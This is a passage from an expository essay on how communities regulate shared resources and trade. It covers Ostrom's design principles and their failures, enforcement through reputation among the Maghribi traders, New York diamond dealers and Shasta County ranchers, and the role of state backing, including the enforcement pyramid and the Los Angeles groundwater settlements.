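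Persistent offenders need a stronger deterrent. Japanese villages confiscated the illegal harvest and held offenders' tools and horses until they paid. In the most serious cases, villagers shunned or banished the offender, who then lost all the benefits of membership. In Castellón, two-thirds of the people who paid a fine in a given year did not appear in the book again. That is consistent with Ostrom's explanation, but some of them may have had no second emergency, or may have escaped notice the next time. One man faced 13 accusations of theft in 1486 and made five against others, largely as part of a quarrel between two families.

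Small fines probably do little to stop a farmer from stealing once to save a harvest. They work in groups that can survive an occasional theft and expect the thief to go back to following the rules.

### Where groups failed

Ostrom compared the long-lived arrangements with others that had failed or seemed fragile. The table gives her ratings for the cases outside the Los Angeles area.

| Case | Her verdict | Principles missing | Principles only weakly present |
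|---|---|---|---|
| Bodrum and Izmir, Turkey (fisheries) | Failure | All the others | Recognition |
| Mawelle, Sri Lanka (fishery) | Failure | Boundaries, say in the rules, dispute settlement, recognition, nesting | None |
| Kirindi Oya, Sri Lanka (irrigation) | Failure | All except boundaries | None |
| Mojave, California (groundwater) | Failure | Boundaries, suitable rules, monitoring, graduated sanctions, nesting | None |
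| Alanya, Turkey (fishery) | Fragile | Boundaries | Say in the rules, dispute settlement, recognition |
| Gal Oya, Sri Lanka (irrigation) | Fragile | None | Dispute settlement, recognition |
| Port Lameron, Nova Scotia (fishery) | Fragile | Recognition, nesting | Say in the rules |

At Bodrum, the Turkish government encouraged some fishers to build trawlers in the 1970s and rarely enforced its own ban on trawling within three miles of the coast. The trawlers' early success drew in more boats, until the fleet as a whole cost more to run than it earned. By 1983 six groups, from small-boat fishers to charter captains, were competing for the same fish, and the cooperative that had tried to mediate between them had disappeared. Almost any limit would have favoured one group over another. At Alanya, about 100 fishers who all used the same technology had agreed on a rotation of fishing sites. But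 they had no rule to keep newcomers out, so a rush of new boats could have ruined them too.

The fishers of Mawelle had excellent rules for taking turns but could not enforce a limit on how many people took part. They fished from the beach with nets half a mile long and had room to use only two at once. An elaborate sequence gave every net a chance at the best place and the best time of day. The anthropologist Paul Alexander saw no disputes over the order of the nets in two years, although three men were murdered in the village during his stay.

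The trouble came from inheritance and rising prices. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets one share brought 1/160 of the catch. If two sons inherited a share jointly, each received 1/320. A son who helped to build a twenty-first net instead would receive 1/168. Each family could gain by adding a net, but every new net reduced what the existing ones caught. A 1933 law limited the nets to those then in use, of which 32 were registered, but by 1945 there were 71. In the 1960s local faction leaders used their political connections to register more, and the total reached 108, when 20 to 30 would have been enough. The other fishers tried to leave the new nets out of the sequence. After a brawl at sea, police stayed in Mawelle for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns, so the outside enforcer imposed the opposite of what most of the fishers wanted.

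At Kirindi Oya, farmers flooded their fields because standing water suppresses weeds and saves labour. Those near the top of the canals took far more water than their crops needed, and those at the bottom could not rely on getting any. Until 1958, local irrigation headmen enforced the rules in return for a share of the crop, so they gained from a good harvest. They were not always impartial, because large landowners strongly influenced their selection. A reform replaced them with secretaries who received a fixed sum per acre, whether or not anyone cultivated the land. By the mid-1970s, officials had pursued none of the 200 reports of water theft. Secretaries did regularly take farmers to court for not paying the acreage fee, which funded the secretaries' pay.

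Another Sri Lankan irrigation project, Gal Oya, had been in much the same state. In the early 1980s a Sri Lankan research institute and Cornell University sent young graduates to live among the farmers and help them with small tasks, such as mending a broken gate. The farmers then formed groups of 12 to 15 along each field channel, and later larger bodies to represent them. On one channel that had not carried water to its far end for about twenty years, 15 Tamil and 12 Sinhalese farmers cleared the bed together. Ostrom doubted that the farmers and officials would have managed this without outside help. The outsiders helped the farmers start making their own rules but did not enforce any.

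In Port Lameron, a pseudonym for a harbour in Nova Scotia, 99 fishers divided their waters by type of gear, which anyone could check from another boat. When a man from a neighbouring harbour set his lines across a local fisher's, the local complained over the radio and others listening backed him up. The offender apologised, knowing that the locals might otherwise cut his gear loose. But the federal government did not recognise these rules. It regarded the whole coast as open to all and began licensing fishing there under a single policy. Many fishers responded by taking out licences for kinds of fishing they did not do, in case they needed them later.

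The Mojave case shows that access to courts and elected bodies is not enough. A single water agency tried to settle everyone's rights across 15 groundwater basins through a lawsuit, although residents disagreed about whether all of the basins were short of water. After bitter political fights and several recall elections, the lawsuit stopped in 1974 and pumping continued without limits.

### How far the principles reach

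Ostrom called her list of eight principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that they were necessary for success. She derived them from cases she had selected for lasting a long time, so the fit between those cases and the principles does not test them. The failures are a better check, since none had more than three of the principles, but there are only a handful. A later survey of 91 studies, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, found the principles well supported. But Garrido (2011), in *Las instituciones de riego en la España del este*, re-examined the Spanish irrigation communities and concluded that they did not always follow the principles, while still finding Ostrom's theory useful for understanding how they worked.

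Members of the successful groups also stayed in one place for generations, expected their children to inherit the land, and did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnic background. Such people would care a lot about the future and their reputations under almost any rules. The Turkish and Sri Lankan failures mostly involved newcomers or rival groups. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the success came from the rules and how much from the communities that adopted them, at least from these cases alone. The cases were also fairly small, with at most about 15,000 users, who depended heavily on the resource and suffered if they ruined it.

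Treating the principles as regularities also limits how a government can use them. It cannot use them to work out how many cows a pasture can feed or how large a fine should be, and it cannot just copy the rules of Törbel or Valencia, because rules need to suit local conditions. The principles can help identify what a struggling group lacks, but a formal reform that supplies it may not help. The 1958 reform at Kirindi Oya gave farmers elected committees that set planting dates, but large landowners took the main positions on some committees, and the secretaries who were supposed to stop water theft had little to gain by doing so.

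## The case that reputation and repeated dealing are enough

Ostrom's villagers hired guards, levied fines and held court. Another view of self-regulation holds that many groups need none of these. If people expect to deal with one another again and hear about it when somebody cheats, they can stop doing business with the cheat. The prospect of losing that business is enough to deter cheating, without lawsuits or fines. In the earlier condition for keeping a rule, this means setting the penalty F to zero and relying on the value of future dealings.

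### How a cheat loses every partner

Suppose a trader can gain 100 by cheating one of his 20 regular partners. His future trade with all 20 is worth 135 today, or 6.75 for each. He still profits greatly from cheating if only the victim drops him, since he loses just 6.75, but he would have done better to stay honest if everyone drops him and he loses the full 135. Honesty pays only if cheating would lose him more than 100/135 of his trade, or just over 74 per cent, so at least 15 of the 20 partners must hear of the offence and stop trading with him.

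If 90 per cent of a trader's partners hear that he cheated but only 80 per cent of those refuse to trade with him, he loses 72 per cent of his trade, worth about 97, and still gains by cheating. Slow news has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, he loses only 98 if everyone joins the boycott but it starts three periods late.

A partner who joins the boycott gives up profitable business over a wrong done to somebody else, so it isn't obvious why anyone would join. This is second-order free riding again. The economic historian Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, offered a solution for merchants who hire agents. An agent in good standing has all 135 to lose, so a merchant can trust him with goods worth 100. A known cheat whom the other 19 merchants shun has only 6.75 to lose. The remaining merchant would have to pay the cheat far more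 to keep him honest, so it is in the merchant's own interest to hire somebody else. But this works only while each merchant expects the others to keep up the boycott. If they all expect the others to forgive the cheat, he is as safe to hire as anyone.

Third parties can also vouch for people. Wolitzky describes research by Dean Karlan and colleagues in two shantytowns in Lima, where residents could borrow from a friend of a friend because a borrower who failed to repay would lose their mutual friend. In the researchers' model, the weakest friendship in the chain between borrower and lender limits the size of the loan. Their survey of who spent time together and who had borrowed from whom broadly fitted this prediction.

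### What if nobody knows who cheated?

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proved that a community can sustain cooperation even when its members keep changing partners and know only their own experience. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who is cheated then cheats every later partner. Those partners do the same, so the number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first. In a group of 1,000, most people would be cheating after about ten rounds, including people who deal with the first cheat. A member who is patient enough to care about being cheated later therefore stays honest.

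Few real communities would punish everybody for one person's offence, and the scheme is also fragile. Wolitzky reports later work, partly his own, in which each person has a small chance of being someone who always cheats. If that chance is 1 per cent, a group of 1,000 has about ten habitual cheats. One more barely changes how much cheating people meet, so an otherwise honest member has no reason not to cheat. In a large enough anonymous group, cooperation then breaks down almost completely, however patient the members are.

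Gossip can solve this problem, while knowing whom one is dealing with solves it only if the same pairs meet often. If partners tell each other what they know about everyone else's standing, each person learns enough to treat cheats and honest people differently, and cooperation becomes possible again. Kandori's 1992 article also shows that a community can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates it systematically. So reputation can replace courts and fines in theory, but somebody has to keep the labels accurate.

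### The Maghribi traders

The most disputed historical example comes from the eleventh-century Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt who sent goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could report a low price and keep the difference. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied how the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, dealt with this risk. He used the geniza documents, papers that survived in a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo. He concluded that the traders formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, passed on news by letter, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

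Faille's review of Greif's later book describes a letter that illustrates how the pressure worked. Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, had asked his associate Joseph in Egypt to pay two creditors. Joseph had not paid them, and they were sending condemnations around the Mediterranean. "My reputation is being ruined," Sumhun complained. News evidently travelled far enough to worry him. But by his own account Joseph was at fault, so a boycott might have punished the wrong man.

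In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his summary of the argument, Greif argues that twelfth-century Genoese merchants relied mainly on legal enforcement and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent, while a Maghribi agent who cheated one Maghribi merchant risked his business with all of them.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, rejected this account. They argued that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and went into business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples showed that a closed coalition existed. They accepted that some traders had a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements, but thought it was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded. In their view, the Maghribis combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

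Greif replied in *The Maghribi traders* that he had always said the Maghribis used courts for various purposes. He denied that courts had governed relations between merchants and their agents, and argued that his critics had misread their evidence. The legal scholar Bernstein later suggested, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, treating the coalition as a network of linked clusters of merchants. That makes it easier to see how news about an agent could have mattered even if the group had no sharp boundary.

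Both sides therefore agree that reputation mattered and that the traders sometimes went to court, but they disagree about how much of the enforcement each provided. The Maghribi case may well show that reputation can support long-distance trade, but since the traders could also use courts, it can't show that reputation alone would have been enough. The group's end is little evidence either way. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, an Egyptian ruler barred non-Muslims from trade between Egypt and the Far East, and the Maghribis faded into the wider Jewish community.

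### Diamond dealers in New York

Diamond dealers often sell stones on credit, even though a buyer could refuse to pay, carry a fortune abroad in his pocket and sell it there. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied how New York's dealers made such sales safe while largely avoiding the courts. They sealed large deals with a handshake and a few traditional words. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club, the city's main trading club, agreed when they joined that the club's own arbitrators would settle their disputes.

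The arbitrators knew the trade, and they worked in private and faster than a court. A court also might not compensate a dealer for business he lost because a buyer did not pay him on time. The dispute could stay confidential if the loser of an arbitration paid, but otherwise the club told dealers in New York and abroad that he had not. Bernstein compared a dealer's good name to a bond, a deposit that he forfeits if he breaks his word.

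Richman's *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation* emphasizes the weakness of the courts more than the merits of arbitration. A court cannot recover diamonds that have left the country, so dealers need another way to enforce their agreements. Most dealers were Jewish, and many came from families that had been in the trade for generations, so a cheat could lose his place in the community as well as his customers. A review of Richman's book *Stateless Commerce* from the Independent Institute describes penalties that affected the careers and marriages of a dealer's children. These ties also kept people out, because someone without family or community connections had trouble getting credit, however honest he was. The trade therefore missed out on newcomers who might have done the work better or more cheaply.

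The system used formal penalties as well as gossip. Esoteric Revue's *Stateless Commerce* (2017), a set of notes on the same book, describes how the club fined or suspended members who took a dispute to court. So the dealers had written rules, a tribunal and fines, much like the irrigators of Valencia. Members had a reason to obey the tribunal because their reputations were at stake. The tribunal also decided who deserved a bad reputation. Without it, other dealers might not have known whom to believe when two members accused each other of cheating.

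### Cattle trespass in Shasta County

The ranchers of Shasta County, in northern California, came closer to managing without formal enforcement. When a cow strays onto a neighbour's land and eats his crop, its owner is liable for the damage in "closed range", but generally not in "open range" if the land is unfenced. The economist Ronald Coase had used the example of a rancher and a farmer to argue that, if bargaining costs nothing, neighbours will reach the same efficient arrangement under either rule by paying each other to change their behaviour.

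*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) examines how real neighbours behaved. They cooperated but paid little attention to their legal rights. Nearly everyone believed that a rancher should control his animals and make up for any harm they did, including in open range. Someone who found a stray usually phoned the owner, and might feed the animal until he came for it. People kept a rough mental account of such favours, and few expected payment in cash. A rancher whose cow had trampled a garden might help to mend a fence instead.

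An owner who repeatedly let his animals stray first heard complaints and then became a subject of gossip. If that failed, neighbours might threaten the animals or even harm them, but they rarely sued. The sequence resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, although no association had set it out and the victims applied it themselves.

Informal pressure worked less well on people who didn't care what others thought. Ellickson describes a cattleman named Frank Ellis, who was notoriously indifferent to his reputation among his neighbours. When informal pressure failed to stop stray cattle, some residents turned to the law and petitioned the county to declare their area closed range. Informal pressure also worked less well on strangers, who had no continuing dealings with the neighbours. A review of Ellickson's book, *Order Without Lawyers*, reports that longtime ranchers prided themselves on solving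 their own problems, except when rustlers stole their animals.

Shasta County is strong evidence that people can keep order without thinking about the law, but the conditions were favourable. A rancher gained little by letting one cow stray, and he could expect to need his neighbours' help for years. The police and courts also protected the ranchers' land and herds, so neighbours quarrelled about strays without having to fight over who owned the fields.

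### Last deals and new names

Even if everybody would shun a trader for stealing, he has reason to steal when he can take more than his future business is worth. Careful partners will therefore limit how much they entrust to him, and some profitable deals won't happen.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when both sides know which deal will be their last. Suppose two selfish traders know they will deal exactly ten times. Both will cheat in the tenth deal because they have no future business with each other to lose. Both can foresee this, so honesty in the ninth deal earns them nothing in the tenth, and they cheat in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. It fails if neither knows which deal will be the last, and real people often cooperate for a while even when they do know. Families can also help, because a diamond dealer close to retirement still has reason to be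 honest if his son will inherit his customers.

The threat is also weaker when people can leave a group or return to it under a new name. Wolitzky discusses this problem in online markets such as eBay, where buyers rate sellers they may never deal with again. A cheat who can open a new account can never end up worse off than a newcomer. The market can respond by making newcomers trade on poor terms at first. In the running example, where trade is worth 15 per period, newcomers would have to earn nothing for 13 periods to deter someone from cheating for a gain of 100. A returning cheat would lose 101 over that time, as would an honest newcomer.

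Ratings also have to be truthful. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers tended to rate buyers soon after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. This looks like retaliation, and fear of it may have discouraged cheated buyers from complaining. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers leave bad ratings for buyers.

Someone who keeps track of cheats may also take bribes. The economist Avinash Dixit, in lecture slides on private enforcement, considers a middleman who sells traders information about their partners. Let H be what each trader earns from an honest deal, C what each earns if both cheat, W what a cheat earns from an honest partner, r the interest rate and F the middleman's fee per deal. Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, shows that the system stays honest only if

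r(W − H) ≤ F ≤ (H − C) − r(W − H).

If H is 10, C is 2, W is 30 and r is 0.1, the fee must be between 2 and 6. Below 2, the middleman gains more from a cheat's bribe than he loses in future fees. Above 6, traders keep so little of the gain from honesty that the threat of losing it doesn't deter them from cheating.

### Why medium-sized groups may do worst

News also spreads less well in a large group. *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (Dixit, 2003) models this with traders placed around a circle, where distance can be geographic, economic or social. Each trader meets a random partner in each of two periods. Nearby traders meet more often and are more likely to hear of each other's cheating, but trade between distant partners brings larger gains. A trader who cheats in the first period profits immediately but does worse in the second if his new partner has heard about it.

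In a small enough circle, everyone is honest with everyone. Past a critical size, traders become willing to cheat their most distant partners. Dixit explains in his slides that growth has two opposite effects. Adding traders moves the existing ones further apart, so a cheater's next partner is less likely to have heard the news. But a cheater also has more to lose, because he risks his dealings with the added traders. For plausible parameter values the first effect is larger, so people deal honestly over a shorter distance as the circle grows.

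Suppose the group can then pay an outside enforcer who makes everybody honest at a fixed cost per trader. Dixit's formula for the average gain from honest trade, before any such cost, is

V(X, L) = α/(α − θ) × (1 − e^(−(α−θ)X)) / (1 − e^(−αL)),

where L is the distance to the farthest trader, X is the distance over which traders are honest, α is how fast meetings become rarer with distance, and θ is how fast the gains from trade grow with it. The table uses an α of 1, a θ of 0.5 and an enforcement cost of 0.5 per trader. The distances over which reputation keeps people honest are assumptions chosen to show the pattern.

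| Distance to farthest trader | Distance over which reputation keeps traders honest | Average gain with reputation alone | Average gain with an outside enforcer, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 1.26 |

The small group does best with reputation and the large one with an enforcer. The medium-sized group gets at most 0.96, less than either of the others. It is too large for gossip to work well, but its members do not yet trade over long enough distances to get full value from an enforcer. If enforcement cost 0.8 per trader, even an enormous group would earn less than the 1.24 that the small group earned without paying for enforcement. Dixit notes that the model compares groups of different sizes and does not follow one group as it grows, so it doesn't show how long a growing trade would stay in the less profitable middle range.

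Size is probably not the only thing that stops news and pressure from spreading. Wolitzky describes a study of rural Kenya by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty, who found that ethnically diverse areas raised less money for their schools and that school committees there put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees. Their explanation was that people could apply social pressure within an ethnic group but not across groups.

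Courts can also weaken a reputation system before they are good enough to replace it. A trader who has lost his partners' trust can fall back on contracts that a court will enforce. Suppose his reputation earns him 15 more per period than those contracts would. If better courts make the contracts worth 5 more per period, his reputation is worth only 10 per period, or 90 in total, so a gain of 100 is now enough to tempt him to cheat. Masten and Prüfer (2014) likewise find that courts undermine enforcement by the community, although each suits some kinds of deal better than the other.

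### What happened to the diamond trade

Diamond dealing long seemed to be the best example of a large modern business that ran on trust. Its later growth and changes tested the theory. From the 1980s, Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from the Indian state of Gujarat, built a huge cutting industry with lower wages. By the time Richman wrote his chapter on globalisation, India polished nine out of ten diamonds, and Indian merchants had become prominent in Antwerp and New York.

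The Palanpuris' success partly supports the case for reputation, since they too relied on family and community ties. But those ties limited how far a business could expand. Richman quotes an Indian exporter who said he had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp. Dealers from different communities also had to trust one another, but Jewish and Palanpuri dealers could not easily damage each other's standing at home. Each community had a reason to discipline its own members, so that outsiders would keep trading with the whole group. Richman expected this to become harder as the communities grew and their members knew one another less well.

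Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants had eroded and that they had lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Dixit's model would predict this, but growth was not the only change. De Beers, which had long controlled most of the supply of rough stones, had begun selling jewellery under its own name, and other sellers had moved online. Both changes let customers bypass the dealers, which may have made a dealer's place in the trade less valuable and so less worth protecting.

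Meanwhile, disputes reached the courts that dealers had prided themselves on avoiding. The trade journalist Even-Zohar (2008) reported on an award of about $640,000 against an Israeli dealer who said nobody had properly told him about the hearing. Both sides petitioned a New York court. A later case, over the end of a partnership between two large diamond companies, involved $209 million. One company questioned whether the supposedly neutral arbitrator had ties to the other. According to JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, a federal judge upheld the award but called the objections "far from frivolous". The familiarity that had made arbitration possible in a small trade now raised doubts about the arbitrator's neutrality.

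The Israeli diamond exchange responded by having a retired judge preside over arbitrations worth $400,000 or more. In *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange*, a spokeswoman told National Jeweler that no single case had prompted the change and that it would increase the Israeli legal system's confidence in the exchange's arbitration. In New York, the lawyer Ben Kinzler told JCK that the Diamond Dealers Club had done well at "restoring credibility" to its tribunal and that the tribunal could handle any routine sale.

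Kinzler later represented a dealer, Elie Hanono, who wanted to stay out of that tribunal. Hanono had resigned from the club by e-mail in August 2018, and its managing director had replied "confirmed receipt". Four years later, Hanono's company sold a 15.88-carat grey diamond for $794,000 to the company of a man who was still a member. The buyer came to believe the stone was stolen and took the claim to the club in 2025. In *Elegant Jewelry NY, Inc. v Australian Diamond Supply, Ltd*, the New York judge Morales-Minerva (2026) permanently stopped the arbitration because the sale took place after Hanono left. She did not rule on whether the diamond was stolen. Leaving the club had evidently not stopped Hanono from selling an expensive stone to one of its members.

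## The case that self-regulation needs public authority behind it

The New York diamond dealers had their own tribunal, but a state court decided whether the tribunal could hear a claim against someone who had left the club. Many people who study regulation think a group can write its own rules and apply them from day to day, but usually needs the state's backing to succeed. Besides raising the chance of getting caught (p) and the penalty (F), that backing can protect the value of membership (v) from people who never joined.

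### Persuasion first, with penalties in reserve

The best-known way of combining state power with self-regulation is the enforcement pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) described in *The Benign Big Gun*. They wanted to settle a dispute between people who think companies obey the law only under threat of punishment and people who think persuasion works better. Braithwaite had watched inspections and interviewed managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and he thought both sides were partly right. Some managers would exploit an inspector who only asked nicely, while others took pride in looking after their patients or workers and resented being treated as cheats. One nursing home administrator complained that a certain agency's nurses "always assume the worst". An individual manager could also behave well one month and badly the next.

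An inspector who can't tell in advance what sort of manager he faces can start with persuasion and adjust to the manager's response. The political scientist John Scholz showed that this can make sense even if firms care only about money. In his model, a regulator and a firm play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

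The pyramid replaces Scholz's single punishment with a series of them. In Ayres and Braithwaite's main example, the agency goes through these steps, moving to the next only if the last one fails:

1. An inspector tries to persuade the firm to fix the problem.
2. The agency sends a warning letter.
3. It imposes a civil fine.
4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence for a time.
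6. It revokes the licence permanently.

Most cases should end at the first step, persuasion, which is why the pyramid is wide at the bottom. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, adds that the agency should move back down the pyramid once the firm reforms. He would normally start with a conversation even if a nuclear plant had put thousands of lives at risk. Persuasion works on managers who mean well, and fines and prosecutions work on those who weigh the cost of the law against the gain from breaking it. Neither helps if a manager lacks the engineering knowledge to run the plant safely, so at the top of the pyramid the agency removes people or closes the business.

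The intermediate penalties matter because an agency that can only revoke licences can rarely use that power against minor breaches. Suppose losing its licence would cost a television station 1,000, but the public would tolerate revocation for only one minor breach in 100. The expected penalty for a minor breach is then 10. A fine of 50 that the agency could impose for half of all minor breaches would raise the expected penalty to 25. Rising penalties also discourage stalling. Unless penalties grow while it waits, a firm that expects to reach a deal with the agency eventually can gain by holding out, because it postpones its costs and may win concessions.

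Severe penalties at the top can be inexpensive for the agency if it seldom has to use them. Suppose 100 firms would each save 100 by breaking a rule, and the agency has the budget to prosecute only five, costing each of those 1,000. If it chooses offenders at random, each firm faces an expected penalty of 50, so they all break the rule. But the agency could announce the order in which it will prosecute firms that ignore a warning. The first five know they would be prosecuted, so they comply. That puts the next five at the front of the queue, so they comply too, and so on down the list. The agency prosecutes nobody, provided the firms believe it would carry out the five prosecutions.

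The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on a study of 96 Australian agencies. Some had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting production on an oil rig, and hardly ever used them. But the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. In Britain, the sociologist Keith Hawkins found that water pollution inspectors hinted at dreadful consequences if a company was prosecuted, when the likely result was a trivial fine. Such a bluff may work for years, but any company willing to go to court can expose it.

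In *Responsive regulation*, on his website, Braithwaite lists later studies that he considers evidence of success, including a 2016 review of what deters corporate crime. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the idea that a tough enough final penalty encourages cooperation in every field. Its evidence is that peaceful resistance to governments succeeds twice as often as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a peaceful movement less effective. This is a good reason not to apply the theory to uprisings, but it has little bearing on fines for factories.

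### How a threat makes an industry regulate itself

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. At the bottom, the industry regulates itself. If that fails, the state moves to "enforced self-regulation", an idea from Braithwaite's earlier work. *Regulatory Theory* explains that businesses still do much of the work, but the state has a central role in setting standards, monitoring and enforcement. The levels above that are ordinary government rules, first with penalties that officials may choose to impose and then with automatic ones. An industry that prefers to stay at the bottom has a reason to make its members follow the rules.

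Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for cases where a group regulates itself to avoid government regulation. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* describes a widespread assumption that industries will regulate themselves, and do it well, only if the government credibly threatens to act.

The threat works only if the industry can avert it by behaving well. Let c be what self-regulation costs each firm and s what state regulation would cost it. Let a be the chance that the state steps in if the industry does nothing, and b the chance that it steps in anyway. Self-regulation is worthwhile for the firms together if

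c < (a − b)s.

If c is 30, s is 100, a is 50 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the right side is 40 and the firms gain by regulating themselves. If b rises to 30 per cent, the right side falls to 20 and they do better to wait for the government. A minister who seems certain to legislate whatever the industry does can therefore discourage self-regulation as much as one who will never legislate.

Even a well-judged threat of state regulation leaves each firm with a reason to free ride. Suppose an industry has 20 firms, regulation would cost each of them 100, and each firm that neglects its duties raises the chance of regulation by two percentage points. Neglect saves that firm 30 and costs it only 2 on average, but it costs the 20 firms 40 in total. The threat gives the industry a reason to discipline its members, but the industry still needs a trade association or some other body to do so. Ayres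 and Braithwaite thought governments could often recruit associations for this job. American nuclear operators, who inspect one another's plants with a federal regulator in the background, are often cited as an example.

Heritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, write that politicians increasingly turn to private bodies in technically complex fields because industry knows more than governments do. This dependence also makes the threat of government regulation less credible, since an industry may doubt that officials who need its expertise could write workable rules without it.

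A poor country may be unable to make a credible threat. Braithwaite accepts that the pyramid needs a big penalty at the top and that big penalties are expensive. He suggests that poorer states enlist campaign groups, or let whistle-blowers bring prosecutions and keep a quarter of the fine. Börzel and Risse (2010), in *Governance without a state*, argue that other pressures can replace a state's threat where the state is too weak to impose rules. An earlier version, *Governance Without Government* (2009), lists these pressures as anarchy, the market and the community. A mining company, for example, might help keep order to avoid chaos around its mine, or because its customers or neighbours would punish it for doing nothing.

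If they are right, self-regulation needs some outside pressure, but not necessarily from a government. *How Much Statehood Does It Take* (Börzel 2012) adds that states contribute more than threats. The history of Los Angeles's groundwater shows what else states can contribute.

### Negotiating in court: the Los Angeles groundwater basins

In the first half of the twentieth century, cities, companies and landowners around Los Angeles pumped groundwater faster than nature replaced it. Under California law, owners of the land above a basin had the first claim to its water, and others could take any surplus. But someone who openly took more than the surplus for long enough could gain a permanent right to that water. Nobody knew how large the surplus was, so lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend it later. The state had therefore created part of the incentive to overpump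 that the users later had to control.

In Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the 30 other producers combined. During the 1930s it tried to negotiate a voluntary cut with them and failed, and in 1937 it sued. The court asked a state agency to study the basin, and in 1943 the agency reported that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, although the basin could safely supply only 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had agreed to cut their pumping by the same proportion.

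Ostrom explains the change with rounded figures. Suppose landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and the other users 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000. Before the lawsuit, the pumping continued if they failed to agree, but once the case was in court, a judge would decide. He might protect the other users in full, leaving the landowners with 4,000, or protect the landowners in full, leaving the others with 10,000. Cutting both by the same percentage would leave them with 8,800 and 13,200. Each side could give up about a quarter of its water for certain or let the judge decide, in which case the landowners risked losing two-thirds and the other users nearly half.

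West Basin was harder, with about 500 parties and seawater seeping into the wells near the coast. The study for the court recommended cutting pumping to 30,000 acre-feet, when users were taking 90,000. A committee of the users' own engineers and lawyers worked out a smaller cut and wrote it into a contract that would bind nobody until the holders of 80 per cent of the water rights had signed. The contract put Ostrom's conditional promise in legal form, so nobody had to fear being the only one to cut back. Enough users had signed by November 1954.

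The city of Hawthorne refused. It increased its pumping while its neighbours cut back, which saved it at least $100,000 over the next seven years, and the water level beneath the city fell. The others sent envoys and gave its mayor a seat on their association's executive committee, without success. In 1961 a judge approved a final settlement and made it binding on everyone, including those who had not signed. Hawthorne appealed, lost and cut its pumping. The process took 18 years and cost about $3 million, which Ostrom put at a tenth of the cost of replacing the basin's water storage. Users in nearby Central Basin learned from this and reached their settlement within four years of going to court, for about $450,000.

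The courts also appointed a watermaster, a state agency that checked the meters and published each user's pumping every year. It avoided prosecuting anyone so that users would keep trusting it, and left them to sue one another. When the Moneta Water Company pumped more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of its annual report to the company, which soon began to comply. Ostrom found very few breaches in the decades after the agreements, but the users had to take legal action against newcomers who started pumping without buying rights.

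The agreed limits in West Basin still allowed users to pump about 64,000 acre-feet, more than double what the basin could safely supply. The users therefore campaigned for a new public district that could tax pumping and spend the money on refilling the basins, and voters approved it in 1959.

Ostrom (2007), in *Engaging Impossibilities and Possibilities*, stressed that the users had relied on public courts and public districts but that no outside authority had forced them to act. This fits the users who sued and negotiated, but not Hawthorne. Pasadena's failed attempt at a voluntary deal also suggests that negotiation without a lawsuit would not have been enough. Still, the users chose limits they could accept, and did so much sooner than a full trial would have. The basins are good evidence that a group may need a public authority to bind its holdouts, but that the authority can leave most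 of the rule-making to the group.

### Puerto Peñasco: order without a right to exclude

The divers of Puerto Peñasco, a Mexican port on the Gulf of California, went much further in regulating themselves without the state, until outsiders arrived. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) describes a cooperative of 22 men who dived for rock scallops and black murex snails. In 2002, working with researchers and a local conservation group, they closed three areas to fishing so that stocks could recover. These reserves covered about 30 per cent of their fishing grounds and had no legal status, because the divers did not wait for government approval.

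The cooperative could threaten to confiscate a member's boat or expel him, but it relied mainly on shame. If someone had fished in a reserve, the others often raised the matter at a meeting without naming him. He could assume that at least one person there knew he had done it. Leaving out his name also protected whoever had reported him, because the divers thought being known as an accuser was as bad as being known as a cheat. When somebody had to confront an offender openly, an older, respected diver did it.

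Cheating was also easy to detect. A diver who cuts out a scallop leaves half of its shell on the rock, where the bright white stands out against the reef. The coastal reserves were visible from the shore, and a trip to the third reserve, around San Jorge Island, took so much preparation that everyone knew who was going. From summer 2002 to spring 2004 the researchers confirmed only 13 cases of poaching in at least 2,000 fishing trips, or at most 0.65 per cent. They may have missed some cases, but they also found few signs of fishing when they dived in the reserves. The density of young scallops in the coastal reserves rose by up to 40.7 per cent.

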